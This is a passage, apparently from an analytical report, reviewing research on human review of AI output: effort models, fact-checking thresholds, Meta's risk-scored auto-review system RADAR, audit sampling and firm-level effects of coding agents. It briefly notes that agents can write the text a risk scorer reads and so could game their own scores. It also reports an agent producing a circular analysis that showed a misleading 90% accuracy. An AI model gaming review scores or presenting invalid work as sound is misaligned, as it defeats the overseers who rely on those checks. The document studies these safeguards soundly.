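A possible explanation for disappointing results from better AI is that people adjust their effort badly. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, work this out in a mathematical model. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time t reviewing and correcting the result. The chance that the project succeeds is

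1 − e^(−(αs + t))

where s is the AI's scale (the logarithm of its size or computing power) and α is how much scale helps on this kind of task. The AI alone succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). The worker knows s, since she can see which version she is using, but has to guess α. She chooses t to maximize the number of successful projects she expects to complete in her working hours.

If she overestimates α, she cuts her review time too much. Suppose that each project takes an hour to set up and that she thinks α is 2.3 times its true value. The formula then gives these results for 100 hours of work:

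| | Review time per project | Projects attempted | Success rate | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 47 | 68% | 32 |
| Weak AI (14% right alone, she believes 30%) | 0.61 hours | 62 | 53% | 33 |
| Better AI (26% right alone, she believes 50%) | none | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| Better AI, judged correctly | 0.69 hours | 59 | 63% | 37 |

With the upgraded AI, she has seven fewer successful projects and is worse off than if she had no AI. Qi and Wang show that this paradox, which the title refers to, appears whenever a worker overestimates the AI by enough. A worker who underestimates the AI still gains from an upgrade, but less, because she spends too long on each project.

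In the last row, the worker's success rate per project falls from 68% to 63% when she gets the AI, even though her beliefs are accurate. She uses the AI to take on more projects, which is the right choice if only the number of successes counts. So a company that sees quality stay flat or decline after buying better AI can't conclude that its workers are making a mistake.

The model has no data of its own and makes strong assumptions. It assumes that all projects are alike and that the worker's chance of correcting a failure doesn't depend on why the AI failed. It also assumes that a failed project earns nothing but causes no further loss, which is why the worker in the third row can rationally stop reviewing an AI that she thinks is wrong half the time. If a failure took her ten hours to repair, as in the break-even example, she would check much more.

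The model's most important assumption for Merali's result is that a worker can never damage a correct answer. Misjudged effort could therefore explain why grades didn't rise with better AI, but not why people finished below the AI's own grade. To score lower than the AI, people must have either failed to get its best answer or replaced it with something worse.

### Which cases to leave to people

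In a fact-checking experiment, people overrode an AI that was more likely to be right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had members of the public judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

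In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for each of 30 statements. From their answers, the researchers estimated V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly when the AI puts the probability of truth at x. If nobody is involved, the AI picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy sends a case to a person only if

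V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI's estimate is 81%, for example, people are right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. When the estimate is 57%, people are right 64% of the time, so they should decide. In this experiment, the rule lets the AI decide on every statement it rates below 33% or above 69% and sends the rest to people.

V(x) is the "sufficient statistic" in the paper's subtitle, because the designers of a system can use it to compare policies without knowing why people respond as they do. This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see, and not on how the system presents it or which other cases it automates. The researchers tested this with about 2,000 new participants, and the accuracy of all five policies they tried was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction from the first stage. These are the main results:

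| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement produced worse results than leaving them out, even though they could see the AI's estimates. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than either. Once the statements were divided, showing people the AI's estimate added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. A small gain is expected, because the statements left for people are the ones on which the AI's estimate is of little help.

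Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the bad overrides to overconfidence. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight. An earlier study found roughly the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. A company would therefore need to know which mistake its reviewers make before trying to correct it.

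The researchers also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they had in 2024. With web access, Sol alone agrees with the database's answers 86.4% of the time. Letting people decide every case would lower this to 83.0%. The best policy still sends 13.9% of the statements to people, but gains only 0.4 points over Sol alone, down from 2.3 points with GPT-4o. In a sample of 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

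Checking an agent's work differs from this experiment, in which the participants were amateurs and the scoring treated every error as equally bad. Companies that set thresholds in production usually care most about the errors that cause harm. Agents also don't normally attach a well-calibrated probability to each piece of work. If an agent were 95% confident in everything, including its mistakes, the reviewer would have no low-confidence work to check.

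### From 106 experiments to 420 papers

The fact-checking result is consistent with other experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all before people had chatbots like today's. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

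When people were better than the AI at the task, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is closer to review than Merali's design is.

Two of the tasks came from a single experiment with the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

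The same team has since built a self-updating version that covers only generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents. As of October 2026, it included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The losses in the earlier analysis were therefore not specific to older AI.

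Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than experiments that didn't. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment, but the studies differ in many other ways, so the division of labor may not be the cause. The new analysis also links AI explanations to larger gains over people working alone, although several experiments on interfaces found that explanations led people to accept wrong answers. Both could be true, because explanations that make people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, will help on average if the AI is usually right.

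Only 54 of the experiments in the new analysis also tested the AI alone, and because the analysis required peer review, many used models that are now out of date. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The comparison is also biased against the combination of a person and an AI, because it is measured against whichever of the two scored higher alone. If they are equally good, chance will put one ahead in each experiment, and the combination has to beat that inflated score. This can produce a small apparent loss where none exists, though it probably can't account for the large losses on tasks where the AI was much better.

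### What people can add

Merali's task descriptions contained or linked to the information participants needed, and anyone could look up the fact-checkers' statements online. But much real work depends on things that nobody has written down. The swimming club's committee wanted to keep the junior fee at £30, and even a stronger model couldn't have learned that from the website's code. Someone who knew would have had to tell it.

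In the test of Magentic-UI, the agent likewise completed far more tasks when a simulated user with a correct plan helped it. Qi and Wang also cite research by Brau and colleagues on demand planning, in which a well-designed process combining people and a forecasting system did better than both the system alone and the usual practice of letting planners adjust its forecasts. So inside knowledge may be most useful when the process specifies where to use it.

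Merali's graders were strangers applying a common standard, so their grades could also miss individual preferences. If a participant rewrote a good AI report in the style her manager likes, the grader might have marked it down even if the manager was pleased. The person who asks for such work partly decides what counts as good, so outsiders' grades will understate what the participant adds.

The strongest argument for human involvement is that some errors can't be seen without expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists a task that a large US company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will quit. The data didn't include who had quit, as stated in the instructions.

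Given the instructions alone, the agent invented a label for "quit" from the other data and then predicted the label from the same data, which made the result worthless. For example, it might count everyone who works late as having quit and then find that working late predicts quitting. The finished analysis looked complete and showed an accuracy of 90% or more. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

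People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those with more data science expertise more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and examined the agent's output. Trust in AI had no clear link to the quality of the result. These patterns are tentative because the study had only 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues present them that way. The agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might detect the circular reasoning by itself.

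Because they were careful, the experts tended to finish less of the task in the half hour. If that pattern holds in ordinary work, the people best able to find a hidden flaw will also review the fewest items per day, unless someone first picks out the items that need them.

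## Ranking work by risk: results from deployed systems

Risk ranking determines which work people check and which needs to pass only automatic checks. The best-documented example is at Meta, which scores code changes by how likely they are to cause an outage. In May 2026, Meta's engineers reported that a system using this score had let more than 331,000 changes into the company's code without the usual human review.

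### From a score to a review queue

The procedure has six steps:

1. Score every item for its risk of causing harm, using facts such as its size, the files it touches and whether those files have caused trouble before.
2. Set a threshold that fits the review budget. A team with time to read 10% of its changes flags the riskiest 10%.
3. Send the flagged items to qualified people.
4. Run automatic checks on the rest, and let the items that pass go ahead.
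5. Have people check a random sample of what went through.
6. Compare the scores with the faults that people found and the incidents that occurred, then retrain the score or move the threshold.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes are harmful:

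| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 94 | 896 | 990 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In the review queue, 6% of changes are harmful, compared with 1% of all changes and 0.44% of the 900 changes outside the queue. The higher share should also help reviewers, since people are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare.

"Catching" a harmful change here only means showing it to a reviewer. If reviewers recognize half of the harmful changes they see, they stop three of the ten, and the automatic checks have to stop the other seven.

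Reviewers could instead spread the same effort over every change. Reviewing the 100 top-ranked changes for 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is also enough time to skim all 1,000 for two minutes each. If 10 of the 1,000 are harmful and 6 of those are in the top 100, reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful changes they review carefully would catch an average of 4.8. Reviewers who catch 30% by skimming would catch 3, but if they catch half, they would catch 5, slightly more than with ranking. Ranking is therefore most useful for faults that take time to find.

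### Sampling what went through

Reviewers who see only flagged changes learn nothing about the four harmful ones that the score missed. Some will cause an outage that everybody notices, but a security hole can go unnoticed for months. If the company retrains the score on what reviewers find, the score will get better mainly at recognizing the kinds of change it already flags.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar system with fast and high-risk lanes. It warns that a high-risk change with a low risk score could bypass rigorous review, and recommends an extra stage to check these routing decisions. A random audit is a simple way to do this.

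 It recommends an extra stage that checks these routing decisions, and a random audit is a simple way to run one.

The audit uses the same reasoning as the 74 clean checks in the section on the cost of checking. If a share q of the unflagged changes is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%. So if reviewers check 300 random unflagged changes and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n clean checks is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

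But auditing a random 300 of the 900 unflagged changes in the example would miss all four harmful ones about one time in five. Showing that the rate of harmful changes is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find no faults, or twice as many if the auditor notices only half of the faults. A company therefore also has to count rare outages and trace each one to its cause.

### How well Meta's score predicts outages

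Meta calls a pull request a diff and rates its risk with the Diff Risk Score. The first production version for whole changes was a logistic regression, a formula that combines about a dozen facts such as the number of files and the author's experience. The code itself was not an input, so a change that only added comments could get a high score because the same file had once caused an outage.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, replaced the formula with a language model trained on past changes, each labeled 1 if it had caused a severe outage and 0 if it hadn't. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to the label 1. They tested both versions on about 181,000 changes from 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused a severe outage.

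| Share of changes flagged | Outages caught by the formula | Outages caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

At a 10% budget the better model caught 42.3%, well short of the 60% in the example. Only about one in 140 of the changes it flagged would have caused an outage. A reviewer who checks 18 flagged changes a day would see one about every eight working days, so severe faults would still be rare, though less so than without ranking.

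Meta first used risk scores to relax its code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it used to block most changes. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) report that Meta held back only 16% of changes for extra scrutiny during the winter 2023 freeze. Engineers landed (added to the shared code) 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, while outages fell by 52%, so outages per landed change fell by about two-thirds.

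Other things may have improved between the two winters. A freeze can also postpone an outage instead of preventing it, because a risky change held until January may cause one then. Still, the result makes it unlikely that letting low-risk changes through did much damage.

The score estimates whether a change will cause a severe outage, but not how bad the outage will be. It also covers only code. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), configuration changes are another large source of incidents, and the company has been building separate models for them.

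### How a change gets through RADAR

Agents have made ranking changes by risk more urgent. Adams and colleagues report that over one year at Meta, monthly changes per developer rose by 51%, and significant lines per human-landed change rose by 105.9%. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code. Agents account for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review.

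Meta's response is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. It applies different rules depending on where a change comes from:

| Source | Requirements before a change can skip normal review | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules | Meta approves the program once | None |
| Program that uses AI to write each change | Risk score and AI review of each change | Set by each organization |
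| Agent following a runbook | Good track record, daily cap, risk score and AI review | Safest 20%, or safest 50% for trusted runbooks |
| Human author | Eligible author and files, risk score and AI review | Safest 5% |

A runbook is a prepared set of instructions for one type of task, such as deleting unused code. When an agent submits such a deletion, RADAR first checks the runbook's record over the last 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents and produced a minimum number of landed changes, and engineers must have rejected or later reversed few of its changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

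RADAR then applies fixed exclusions and won't land changes to open-source code or to code covered by US financial reporting rules, however low their risk scores. This partly makes up for the fact that the scores don't reflect the size of an outage. If the deletion isn't excluded, its score must be within the runbook's limit.

Next, an AI reviewer reads the code. It looks for safe types of change, such as formatting or added tests, and for warning signs, such as a logic error or an exposed password. It can approve the deletion only if it finds no warning signs and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The change must also pass automatic validation. It then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. A daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes per runbook limits the damage a bad runbook can do before someone notices.

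Changes by human authors go through two stages. If a change passes the first, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterward. If it also passes the stricter second stage, nobody has to review it.

Organizations within Meta can set their own limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for changes written by bots and relies on the AI reviewer instead. Adams and colleagues describe monitoring and feedback loops, but no random audit of the changes that RADAR lands.

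### Half a million changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, as many as 25,000 in a day, and landed 331,720 of them. If people had spent five minutes reviewing each landed change, they would have needed about 27,600 hours. The time saved is probably less, because Meta might not have let its agents write so many small cleanups if a person had to read them all.

Compared with other changes, the ones RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate. RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't show that it reviews better than people do.

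In the 2023 test, the half of the changes that the language model rated safest contained 11.5% of the outages. Choosing that half therefore gives an outage rate about one-eighth of the rate in the riskier half, before any review. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favors routine tasks, which could plausibly account for much of the remaining difference.

The gap between the two ratios also suggests that RADAR's changes still contain a fair number of mistakes, but in places where a mistake does little harm. If RADAR were simply much better at finding mistakes, reversals should have fallen nearly as far as incidents.

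The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look better than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate its rates per reviewed change, including about 203,600 changes that it didn't land. If none of those landed by another route, and the comparison rates count only landed changes, RADAR's incident rate per landed change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and its reversal rate would be slightly over half the rate for other changes.

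A fair test would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a human reviewer. The closest evidence in the paper is a footnote, which seems to mean that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is useful, but the experts knew the outcomes and worked for the company that built RADAR.

However, RADAR doesn't need to beat human reviewers to be worthwhile. If other changes cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, and RADAR's changes at one-fiftieth of that rate, about 18 of RADAR's 535,290 changes would cause incidents. Reviewing every change for five minutes would take people about 2,500 hours per incident, even if they caught all 18. Few incidents would justify that much reviewing, so the case for skipping review here is strong.

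The calculation leaves out smaller faults and what people learn from reading each other's code. Adams and colleagues think the loss of learning is acceptable for now but may grow as RADAR expands. Simple changes are also good practice for new reviewers, whom Catalini and colleagues expect to become scarce.

### Loosening the threshold

Meta raised RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterward, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The paper doesn't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the gain is unknown.

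Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable, but they report reversals and incidents only for the whole period. Suppose RADAR had 10 incidents in its first 400,000 changes and 8 in the next 135,290, after Meta loosened the limit. The incident rate would have more than doubled, but the published total would not reveal the increase. Meta could settle this by publishing separate figures for the two periods, or by applying both limits at the same time to randomly chosen changes.

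### A time that fell by "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, and the paper never defines the figure. DX's newsletter article *What are code reviews even for* interprets it as 3.3 times faster. In that case, a change that takes 10 hours with human review would take about 3 with RADAR, a reduction of roughly 70%. The figure could also mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer than RADAR's, which would bring 10 hours down to about 2.3.

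The paper's other measure is easier to interpret. The median time a change spent waiting for review and in review was 35% lower. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, and simple changes would probably close faster under any system.

### Extra review for the riskiest 5%

Meta has stronger evidence for the riskiest changes, because it ran a randomized trial. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and gave about half of them an additional, recommended reviewer. Authors who tried to land one of these changes without resolving the risk saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

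Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on these changes, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The share whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. The time from submission to landing rose by only 0.45%, so the extra attention caused little delay. But reviewers spent only about 1% more time looking at the code, surprisingly little for a process that adds a reviewer. The trial didn't measure outages, and the abandoned changes may have included useful work as well as dangerous code.

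A lower final score also doesn't necessarily mean a safer change, because authors could see the warning and had a reason to avoid it. In one version of the score, a longer test plan lowered the risk score, so an author could respond by testing more or by only writing a longer description. An author could also split a large change into smaller ones that each score lower but together do the same thing. Splitting is sometimes safer, since small changes are easier to check and reverse.

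Mockus and colleagues found that their model associated additional reviewers and better test coverage with higher risk, probably because experienced engineers already take more care with dangerous changes. An engineer who took the score literally would have asked for fewer reviews. Meta decided it couldn't deploy a score that encouraged this, so it chose other predictors that worked about as well.

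Agents may make this harder because an agent can write the title, test plan and code that the language model reads to score a change. It can also easily revise a change many times. A random audit is a useful safeguard because the auditor judges the change without relying on its score.

### Telling reviewers where to look

A reviewer who is told only that a 900-line change is risky still has to find the problem. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to narrow the search by highlighting the blocks of code that the model weighted most heavily in calculating the risk score. They tested the highlights on outage-causing changes in which experts had marked the responsible lines.

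The top two blocks made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average and included a line responsible for the outage in 53.85% of cases. A reviewer who read only this highlighted code would have missed the cause of nearly half of these outages. Most of the published percentages match fractions of 26, so the test probably covered only about 26 changes. With so few, the true share of outages with a responsible line in those blocks could easily be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

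Engineers who tried the feature sent 55 pieces of feedback, 48 of them negative. They complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. The highlights also didn't show whether a block had raised or lowered the score, so some may have pointed to the safest part of a change. People with complaints are more likely to send feedback, but these complaints describe specific faults. The highlights could help reviewers choose where to start reading, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to skip.

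### Ranking by harm or by effort

Teams outside Meta can use DRS-OSS, a free tool that scores the risk of changes to open-source software. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) report in *DRS-OSS* that the riskiest 30% of changes in their test contained 86.4% of those that introduced a bug. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much work a pull request will give its reviewers. They studied 33,707 agent pull requests and defined those requiring the most review effort as the top 20% by number of reviews and comments.

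| | Meta's score | DRS-OSS | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it predicts** | Severe outages | Bugs | Many reviews and comments |
| **How common that is** | 0.17% | About 26% in the full dataset | About 20% |
| **Share flagged** | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| **Share caught** | 42.3% | 86.4% | 69% |

DRS-OSS has an easier target and a larger budget than Meta's score, so its far better results aren't directly comparable. Its figures are also slightly inconsistent. The accuracy, precision and recall in the paper imply that about 19% of the test changes introduced a bug. If so, the 5% of changes ranked riskiest could contain at most 26% of the buggy ones, but the paper reports 31.5%. The 86.4% figure is therefore best treated as approximate.

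Ranking changes by the effort needed to review them serves a different purpose from ranking them by the harm they could do. A one-line edit to a payment system takes a minute to read and could be disastrous, while 2,000 lines of new tests take hours and can do little damage. A predictor of effort helps a maintainer plan the day or ask an agent to split up a large pull request. Maintainers shouldn't use it to decide which changes skip review, because it would let the payment edit through.

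Size accounts for much of the predicted effort. Dao and colleagues measured how often their model ranked a request needing more effort above one needing less. It did so 96% of the time using all its information and 93% using size alone. On projects the model hadn't seen, these figures fell to 83% and 65%. It also missed some small, safe-looking requests that stalled because the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's subjective feedback.

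Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had less success than Dao and colleagues with the same public collection of pull requests. Using only information available at submission, they explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in the time to merge. They attribute much of the rest to reviewers' availability and each team's habits. Their task was harder because they predicted exact amounts, while Dao and colleagues only had to identify the top fifth. About 28% of the agent requests in Dao and colleagues' study also merged within a minute, and these were probably easy to recognize as needing little review.

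Nobody can review much code in a minute, so some requests took little effort because they were hardly reviewed. The number of comments measures how much attention reviewers gave a change, which may be less than the change needed. If a tired maintainer approves a complicated request without commenting, the request is recorded as low effort, and a model trained on those data will tend to rank similar requests lower.

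## Evidence from software firms and public repositories

If human review limits what agents can contribute, a firm that adopts them should write much more code but finish only a little more work. Two studies from 2026 found this pattern, one at 655 firms and the other among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Review is one possible cause, but slow product decisions, poor code or a lack of interested customers could also leave a gap between code written and software released.

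### Comparing firms that adopt agents at different times

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineers are working on. The records combine code activity on GitHub, tasks in the project tracker Jira, calendar entries, staff data and the use of AI tools. The November 2026 version covers 445 million events by 720,542 engineers, from January 2021 to August 2026.

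The firms adopted agents in different months, so firms that had not yet adopted them could serve as a comparison for those that had. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and firm B in September, and between February and August monthly pull requests rise by 40% at A and by 10% at B. This design treats B's 10% as the growth A would have had without agents, and attributes the other 30 percentage points to agents.

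The comparison works only if firm A would have grown like firm B without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, but a firm might also buy agents as part of a wider push for output. If its managers start demanding more pull requests in the same month, the estimated effect of the agents will include the effect of that demand. The comparison may also understate the effect of official adoption, because engineers at firm B can use AI privately before September.

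### More code than finished work

The table shows the estimated effects of agents in two versions of the paper. The November figures are as Woodruff (2026) reports them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a post in his software newsletter.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version (718 firms, data to March 2026) | November version (655 firms, data to August 2026) |
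|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small and not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

A Jira issue is a record of one task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and engineers resolve it once the code is in use. After adoption, each resolved issue took about 19% more pull requests than before. This ratio is uncertain because the result for resolved issues is borderline, and the increase could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Between none and three-quarters of the growth in pull requests may have turned into finished work.

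In August, Chen and Stratton found that agents barely affected finished work, and they could rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. The November estimate is above that limit. Better agents, longer experience with them and the change in the sample could all have contributed to the difference.

The August version also tested whether firms used the gain to resolve bigger issues or to cut staff while keeping output steady. The predicted time needed per issue didn't change, and total employment didn't fall by more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%.

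### Slower review

The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents, according to Woodruff. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and active review took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. With 35.7% more pull requests, each taking 56.1% longer, about twice as many would be awaiting approval at any moment.

This delay can't by itself explain why so little of the extra code became finished work. If approval takes three days instead of two, the same work is finished a day later. Output stays lower only if the review queue keeps growing, engineers abandon or redo some of the work, or reviewing takes time they would have spent writing code.

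There is good evidence that reviewing takes engineers away from coding. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%. If these figures measure hours, engineers submitted about 76% more pull requests per hour of coding, but lost more than half of that gain because they coded for fewer hours. In questionnaires that Vella and Blincoe (2026) gave to engineers elsewhere, 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and the researchers found a broader move from creating things to verifying them.

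Review labor also grew almost as fast as the number of lines (43.4% and 44%). Reviewers apparently didn't skim to keep up, a better result than the experiments on permission prompts would suggest. Woodruff had predicted that most teams would approve agents' code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He describes review as slower and more rigorous. The labor figures fit "as rigorous as before" a little better, since labor per pull request rose by only about 6%. Most of the 58.5% increase in active review time was probably time the reviewer spent doing other things.

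But if review labor kept pace with the code, a shortage of review hours can't fully explain the gap. Either the extra code was worth less per line, or something after review delayed it. Chen and Stratton have some evidence that the code was worth less. In the August version, a larger share of code updates needed revisions after firms adopted agents, and their model allows AI to lower the quality of code while increasing its quantity. If AI did lower quality, agents that write better code could relieve the bottleneck without more reviewers.

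Adding reviewers may be difficult. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm's review capacity seems to depend on how many people understand each part of its software. But firms may choose these reviewers partly out of habit, and newcomers might be able to handle more reviews than they are usually assigned. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

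Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff points out that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for the study described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all such code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites earlier data, from 2025, by Faros AI, another analytics company, in which teams that used AI heavily had 91% longer review times and 9% more bugs. Those teams may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI, so Chen and Stratton's comparison over time is more convincing.

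### From lines of code to releases

GitHub's records can show where the extra code disappears. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. (Demirer also worked on the model of chained AI steps.) The paper studies three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, "sync" agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and "async" agents take a task and work on it alone.

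The researchers matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might already have been using AI privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI, to see whether people simply become more active around the time they try something new.

Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. (A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together.) Adding sync agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding async agents brought it to 180%. The gains were far from equal at the other stages:

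| Stage | Activity after adopting all three tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same pattern holds for each of the earlier tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while sync agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

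Most of the shrinkage happens between lines of code and commits, before a colleague would normally review anything. Agents may write longer code for the same job, or developers may save larger changes at once. Developers may also be throwing away much of what agents write, which is a kind of checking, but one that a company can't speed up by finding more reviewers. Review of pull requests can explain, at most, the later fall from 2.5 times to 1.3.

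Even that part is hard to interpret, because releases are an imperfect measure of output. A project that publishes a new version every month will make 12 releases a year, even if agents double the improvements in each one. Chen and Stratton's count of resolved issues is a better measure in this respect, because each resolved issue represents a finished task.

### A ceiling on output

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra human effort. Above one, enough code could make up for almost any lack of human effort.

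Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to the shoes. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, people would use only about 2.5% less of it relative to that output. To see what this means for a single stage, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at the start, then

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

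The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output, but doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. If a second stage of the same kind follows, the gain from doubling the code falls from 21% to about 9%.

The equal weights are only for illustration. If code had a weight of 80%, the ceiling for one stage would be 71% instead of 26%. The elasticity estimate of 0.25 comes from the shrinkage itself. It measures how strong the bottleneck would have to be to produce the observed pattern, so it isn't separate evidence that human effort is the bottleneck. If releases rose slowly because agents wrote bloated code or projects kept to a monthly schedule, the same calculation would give a low elasticity.

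Chen and Stratton used their own model to simulate the next five years. In the November results that Woodruff reports, if review keeps its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 (an average of about 10% a year) and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4% (about 35% a year).

The difference between the two scenarios is so large mainly because of the model's structure. When all work has to pass through review and little else can replace it, output can't keep growing faster than review. The first scenario therefore requires that firms find no way around the bottleneck for five years, although Meta already lets many low-risk changes skip human review. The second requires that no other bottleneck, such as deciding what to build, limits output once review is fast. Neither figure is a forecast, but the simulation is useful for showing how much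 could depend on review.

Woodruff worries about how executives will read the 341.4% figure. A company can cut its approval times by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tools, or by approving more changes automatically and setting targets for speed. Both would look the same on a dashboard, and it might take months to find out which had happened.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

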